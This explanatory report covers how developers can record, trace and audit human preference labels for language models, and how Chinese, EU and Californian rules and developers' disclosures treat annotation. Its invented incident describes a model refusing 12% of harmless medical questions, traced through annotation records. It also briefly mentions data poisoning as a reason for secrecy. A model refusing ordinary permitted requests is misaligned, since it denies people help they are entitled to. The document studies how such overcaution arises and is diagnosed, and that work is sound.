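When a model supplies the label, the developer needs a record of the judge instead. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for documenting model judges. The most useful ones for tracing cover the model's exact version, the date of access, the settings, the full prompt and how the final score was calculated. Others cover which other prompts and models the developer tried, whether the test set included hard cases, and how the developer tested the judge's validity and reliability. To validate a judge of medical refusals, a developer could have people label a sample that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, then record how often the judge agreed with them on those questions and on the rest.

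Kunilovskaya and colleagues would also record how the judge handles long material. In their project, Gemini 3.1 Pro read whole papers, while the open models read selected or shortened passages. A record that named only the models would have omitted one possible reason for the difference in their scores. Judges can also change when a provider updates them, so *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends testing them on the same audit set before and after each version change.

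### Tracing an invented incident

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds that its new model refuses 12% of harmless medical questions, while the previous model refused 3%. Investigators test versions saved during training on the same questions. The supervised fine-tuned model refuses 3%, so the demonstrations probably did not cause the increase. But the reward model often scores refusals above good answers, which points to the comparisons as the cause.

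The investigators pull 5,000 recent comparisons in which one response answered a harmless medical question and the other refused. Vendors A and B each supplied half. Annotators preferred the refusal in 30% of these comparisons, up from 8% in older data. Ten of the 200 annotators, five at each vendor, labelled a quarter of the comparisons. The next table shows how often annotators would prefer the refusal under each of three possible causes.

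| Cause | Vendor A | Vendor B | Ten busiest annotators | All other annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change in the guidelines | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A faulty batch from vendor B | 8% | 52% | 30% | 30% |
| The ten busiest annotators | 30% | 30% | 96% | 8% |

If the rise is the same everywhere, the investigators look at dates. Suppose vendor A adopted version 4.0 of the guidelines on 4 May and vendor B on 18 May. If preferences at each vendor shifted when it switched, the new guidelines are the likely cause, because new prompts or response models would normally have reached both vendors together. The investigators compare the two versions and find that version 4.0 removed the exception for general information from the rule against medical advice. To confirm the cause, they can randomly assign annotators to the old or new version and have everyone judge the same pairs.

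If only vendor B's figure rose, its annotators' original answers may show why. Perhaps the annotators still preferred refusals 8% of the time, but a reviewer changed many of their other choices to refusals. In that case, retraining the annotators wouldn't help.

If the ten busiest annotators caused the rise, the developer can relabel their 1,250 comparisons and keep the other 3,750. Before relabelling, it should check their qualifications and reasons, since they might be doctors with a considered view. It should also be careful about accusing any of the other 190 annotators, who judged about 20 of these pairs each. Even if all of them had the usual 8% chance of preferring a refusal, about 13 would choose it at least four times by luck. The ten busiest chose it about 120 times out of 125, which luck can't explain.

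With only merged labels, the investigators could still see that refusals were preferred more often than before, but could not tell which of these causes was responsible. They would have to relabel or discard all 5,000 comparisons. If the mistake came from the guidelines, new annotators following them would repeat it.

A pattern in the labels doesn't prove that the labels changed the model. The developer can test this by correcting the suspect labels and retraining a small reward model, as Movva and colleagues did.

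Influence functions can help when a developer doesn't know which labels to suspect. They estimate how a model's error on a chosen example would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) develops an approximation that needs less compute for large reward models and uses it to detect common biases among annotators. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) explains that in ordinary RLHF developers have to run the calculation through the reward model, while with DPO they can apply it directly to the language model.

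In the incident, the developer could use this method to rank the comparisons by how much they raised the scores of refusals. The developer would still need the records to find out who labelled them and under which rules.

### Auditing a dataset from someone else

Many developers train on preference data they did not collect. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) note in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that reward models often rely on a few public datasets, and propose comparing them by scale, label noise and information content.

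A recipient can first check whether the file allows any test of consistency. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, such a test needs items repeated in different sessions, equivalent items worded differently, random display order, and annotator-level data with several items on each concept. The recipient usually can't add repeats later, because it has no access to the original annotators.

The recipient of a labelled dataset can have its own annotators relabel a random sample. Suppose two of them agree with each other on 75% of the pairs, and each agrees with the received label on 65%. If every pair has a right answer and all errors are independent, the recipient's annotators are right about 85% of the time and the received labels about 71%. The original annotators may have followed different guidelines, so the recipient should ask for those before concluding that the annotators were careless.

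Neither check reveals what the annotators were favouring. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to summarise a dataset's preferences in words. Constitutional AI turns written principles into labels, and their method works in the opposite direction:

1. A model reads each pair with the annotator's choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
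2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, noting which response it favours, if either.
5. The software drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or predict the choices badly, and keeps the best few.

A model judge then labels pairs using only this list, and the researchers count how often it matches the annotators. The method can recover preferences that the judge doesn't share. In one test, the researchers reversed the preferences in a dataset so that the less popular response won. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a list and 66% with a list of principles extracted from 65 pairs.

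The 10% cutoff makes rare behaviours hard to investigate. If harmless medical questions make up 1% of a dataset, the method would drop a principle that applied only to them, so an auditor should run it on those questions alone. Findeis and colleagues also warn that the principles are only correlations, and that several lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a later toolkit that can test a dataset for a fixed list of traits. Its main measure, called strength, is Cohen's kappa between the trait and the annotators' choices, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait favours one response. In MultiPref, the strength of the preference for longer responses was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of experts' labels, 0.37 in both sets from non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, a difference that merged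 labels would have hidden.

Strength can also be misleading when a trait is rare. On data from LMArena, refusing had a strength of only −0.05. That could mean that voters slightly disliked refusals, or that they always rejected them but only 5% of pairs offered a choice between refusing and answering. An auditor should therefore check kappa and the share of relevant pairs separately.

### Privacy, cost and secrecy

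Detailed records can expose annotators' opinions on religion, politics or sex, and removing names may not protect them. In *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013) matched birth dates, genders and postal codes from online profiles with public records such as voter lists. They also found names in attached documents. The names they assigned to profiles were correct 84 to 97% of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) cites another case, in which researchers identified people from film ratings that Netflix had released without names. One annotator's answers to hundreds of prompts could be as distinctive as those ratings.

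Researchers disagree about how much to publish about annotators. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), Prabhakaran and colleagues call for releasing each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, with demographic information where developers can include it responsibly. Bender and colleagues advise reporting demographics only for the dataset as a whole, and as ranges when the group is small. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about faces, replaces annotators' platform identifiers with random ones and, with their consent, includes each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity. Consent makes this fairer, but a rare combination of traits may still identify someone.

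A mixed release can meet most of these concerns. The developer publishes individual answers under codes that it uses nowhere else, gives demographics only as totals, and lets approved researchers link the two on a secure system. According to *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which modelled 5,002 annotators, a larger pool can also help, but only if developers combine the predictions for individuals effectively. Developers can collect less personal data, too. *When the Majority is Wrong* suggests that questions about people's online preferences can replace some questions about traits such as sexual orientation. Inside the company, investigators rarely need names, and codes were enough for every step of the invented incident.

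Recording display order, times and versions costs little once the software does it automatically, but written reasons take annotators' time. If a comparison takes three minutes and a reason adds 30 seconds, asking for a reason every time raises the labour cost by about 17%. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of items adds less than 2%, and the developer can also require them for disputes.

Reconstructing missing records later is expensive and unreliable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that coding 72 annotation tasks from published papers cost €6,300 in staff time, or almost €90 per task. Their coders agreed only 79.2% of the time, partly because the papers were ambiguous.

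Developers also have commercial reasons to hide their guidelines, vendors and judge prompts. Bender and colleagues recommend publishing a data statement even when the data are proprietary. A summary could give the number of annotators, their pay, their agreement and the dates of guideline changes without revealing any items. Outsiders could not use the summary to trace a behaviour, nor could they check its accuracy, but an auditor with confidential access to the label records could do both and publish the findings without the data. This works only if the developer has the records, so it should require them in its contract with the vendor before labelling starts.

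## What the law requires and what developers disclose

China, the European Union and California all regulate the data that developers use to train AI, including its labels, but differ on who can see information about it. Chinese and EU rules mostly concern what a developer does internally and what it can show a regulator. California's law requires developers to publish a summary of the data but requires little detail about annotation.

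### China

China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A provider that labels data during development must write clear annotation rules, train its annotators and check samples of their work. It must also explain its annotation rules to regulators who inspect it. Two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 are much more detailed.

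The first, GB/T 45654-2025, covers generative AI services in general, and its section 4.3 covers annotation. According to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must train annotators in the relevant laws, the annotation rules, the software, and the methods for checking quality and safety. Only people who pass a test may annotate, and providers must retest them periodically and have a way to suspend or remove them. Nobody may both label and review in the same task.

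Providers also need separate rules for functional labels, which train a model to do a task, and safety labels, which train it to respond safely. A demonstration that introduces Beijing to a tourist is a functional label, while a refusal to help someone download pirated software is a safety label. Someone must check a sample of every functional batch by hand. The provider has to relabel the batch if the sample contains inaccurate content, and discard it if the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" content. At least one reviewer must approve each safety label.

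Section 4.3 sets no sample size for functional labels. If 2% of the labels in a batch are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain no errors about two times in three, and a sample of 150 about one time in 20. Since one mistake in the sample can mean redoing the whole batch, providers have a reason to keep samples small.

The standard also bars providers from using commercial training data unless the seller can vouch for its source, quality and safety and supply supporting evidence. This rule seems to cover comparisons bought from an annotation vendor. In addition, at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of the 31 types of risk the standard lists.

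The T in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which a company may ignore unless a law or contract makes it binding. The introduction to GB/T 45654 lists filing, registration and testing among the work the standard supports, particularly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Chinese law requires such services to undergo a safety assessment and file with the authorities, so a company that ignores the standard risks difficulty with either step. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped to draft it, which suggests that large developers find it workable. But CSET considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies are racing to release models.

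"Safety" also has a broader meaning here than in most Western work on AI. CSET notes that it includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unfavourably. Training on safety labels may therefore lead a model to avoid some political subjects, and the mandatory review makes it harder for an annotator who disagrees to get a different answer into the data.

The second standard, GB/T 45674-2025, covers annotation itself and applies to whoever organises the work, such as a vendor. It provides for the arbitrators and correction records used to settle disputed labels. The full Chinese text is now public in a copy hosted by the news service MLex, but CSET had seen no public copy when it published its translation of the 2024 draft in October 2025. In a December overview, CSET (2025) repeated this and criticised China's standards body for often delaying publication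 by months.

The final version recommends far fewer safety labels than the draft, which recommended that they make up at least 30% of fine-tuning labels. The State Administration for Market Regulation reduced this to 3% of all labels, but added a recommendation of at least 200 for each type of risk. With 31 types and one type per label, that makes 6,200 labels, about twice the 3,000 that the 3% recommendation gives for a dataset of 100,000. If more than 5% of the safety labels in a batch fail review, the organiser must discard the batch.

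Under the standard, a distinctive style or personal language is also a defect in a demonstration unless the task requires it. Forcing an answer to an unanswerable question is a defect too, and this rule could discourage models from inventing facts. One of the standard's examples of an unsafe response is a set of instructions for building a perpetual motion machine, because they contradict basic science.

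### The European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit decisions or grading exams. Suppose a company pays recruiters to label old job applications as strong or weak, then uses the labels to train a system that ranks new applicants. Article 10 requires the company to manage the labelling properly, to state what it assumes the labels measure, and to look for biases and gaps in the data. The company has to decide whether "strong" means likely to be hired or likely to do the job well.

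The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. That requirement is sensible where a label can be wrong, but it offers little guidance when two competent recruiters disagree. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include where the data came from and how the company selected and labelled it. The company keeps this file for the authorities and does not have to publish it.

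The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later. Models already on the market before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply. Annex XI requires developers to document the type and origin of their training data, how they obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how they looked for biases. It does not explicitly mention labelling. For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the documentation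 must also describe alignment and fine-tuning where applicable.

The voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, is more explicit. Its documentation form covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. Developers give this information to regulators on request. The code encourages them to consider publishing some of it, but does not oblige them to.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, including data for fine-tuning and alignment. Wan, Klyman and colleagues expect this requirement to make developers more open about their data (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the code of practice. But a summary organised by data source can show that a developer bought human-written data without showing what the annotators were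 told to write.

### California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. It applies to systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers demonstrations and comparisons.

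The law lists 12 subjects for a high-level summary. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed any data, what cleaning or processing it did, and whether it used synthetic data. For labelled datasets, the developer must also describe the types of labels. A phrase such as "preference comparisons and safety ratings" would probably satisfy that item. A reader would learn that people or models had compared responses, but not who they were or what they considered a good response.

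### What the rules leave out

The table shows what each set of rules requires about annotation. For China, it covers the two recommended standards.

| | China | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of how labelling was done | Yes | Yes | Under the voluntary code | Types of label only |
| Training and tests for annotators | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | No |
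| A separate reviewer | Yes | Not specified | No | No |
| Public information about the data | No | No | Summary | Summary |
| An agreement score | No | No | No | No |
| Release of each annotator's labels | No | No | No | No |

The Chinese standards require "quality indicators", but the developer chooses them and could measure agreement or only count spelling mistakes. A duty to report agreement for each type of task, along with the version of the guidelines, would be more useful than a compulsory minimum agreement score, which vendors could meet by dropping difficult items.

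China's rules come closest to preserving each annotator's answers. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires annotation platforms to log who did what and when, in enough detail to trace how the data was processed. An investigator might be able to recover individual answers from those logs. Elsewhere, a developer could probably keep only the majority answer and still comply with the law.

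None of the rules gives people a say over which values the labels express, or requires annotators to resemble the people who will use the model. Article 10 requires representative data for high-risk systems, but representative data doesn't ensure representative annotators. For example, recruiters in one city could label all the job applications from every region of a country.

### What developers have published

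Chalkidis examined documentation up to August 2025 for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each. Three concerned the model's objectives: what they were, who chose them and which took priority. The others concerned the design of the annotation task, the annotators, the prompts, and the filtering, volume, use and publication of the data. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information that met open-science standards).

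High-quality information was available only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, and disclosure declined sharply or stopped for later versions. Meta's record is typical. In 2023, it reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described tests of grammar, reading comprehension and judgment for people who wrote demonstrations, but it did not give the annotators' number or demographics. For Llama 3, it wrote that models had generated most of the fine-tuning data. The Llama 4 model card in 2025 mentioned only "human-generated data from our vendors", combined with synthetic data. Gemma's documentation did not answer six of the ten questions.

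Chalkidis did the grading alone, so no one has measured how far another reader would agree with the individual grades. Early projects also produced research papers, while later models came with system cards that focus on test results. This change explains part of the decline, although developers chose the format.

Some recent system cards still mention annotators, but only briefly. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists much the same kinds of work as its 2024 documentation for Claude 3.

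In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve of these concern how the developer acquired its data. Three of those twelve cover data newly made by people: its main sources, the instructions given to the people who made it, and those people's pay, location and protections.

| Developer | Data-acquisition indicators met, out of 12 | EU code of practice, late 2025 |
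|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | Signed |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | Not signed |
| Writer | 7 | Signed |
| Google | 4 | Signed |
| Meta | 4 | Not signed |
| Anthropic | 3 | Signed |
| Amazon | 2 | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 2 each | Not signed |
| OpenAI | 1 | Signed |
| Mistral | 0 | Signed |
| xAI | 0 | Signed in part |
| Midjourney | 0 | Not signed |

These totals limit the possible scores on the three indicators. IBM met all three, AI21 Labs at least two, OpenAI at most one, and Mistral, xAI and Midjourney none. Mistral has agreed to document its data for regulators, but a company can do that without telling the public anything. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft China's detailed rules on annotation but have published very little about their own annotation.

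A company can earn a point without describing its annotators. In the 2024 edition, several did so by stating that they used no human labour to create training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that, among the developers that acknowledged outside data labour, only Stability AI disclosed wages.

The average score across the 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline. Only nine indicators stayed the same, several others became stricter, and the mix of companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers had to write Anthropic's report from public sources, which may have lowered its score. Individual cases show the decline more clearly. For example, Meta lost its point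 for disclosing the instructions it gave to people who created data.

### Reasons for secrecy and for disclosure

Competition is the most obvious reason to withhold information. Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that it kept information on 27 of the 100 indicators private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This is a reasonable defence for withholding detailed guidelines, which can take months to develop and would help a rival copy a model's behaviour, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of annotators or their pay.

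Google cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad training data. An attacker who knew which vendor a developer used could try to get hired there or rent a worker's account, but knowing an agreement score would hardly help the attacker. Copyright lawsuits also discourage openness about training data, though they mainly concern books and websites rather than annotators' comparisons.

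Chalkidis suggests explanations other than secrecy for the lack of disclosure. Developers may have little new to report about human feedback, be more interested in reasoning and agents, or now rely mostly on labels from models. They could easily tell the public if any of these were true. Because they don't, the public cannot distinguish a developer that has stopped using annotators from one that employs thousands. Chalkidis calls this labour obfuscation because it hides both the workers' contribution and their working conditions.

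Disclosure can also help the developer. Outsiders could spot the contradictory scales in OpenAI's instructions for rating toxic text only because OpenAI published the instructions. Customers may also want the information. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, the three most open developers in the index, all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build products on a model. Their openness shows that disclosure is feasible, but they probably gain more from it than a company whose users mostly want a free chatbot.

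Vendors' contracts are another obstacle to disclosure, but a developer may still be able to explain why it can't release something. Wan and colleagues generally gave a company the point if it clearly described a contract that prevented disclosure.
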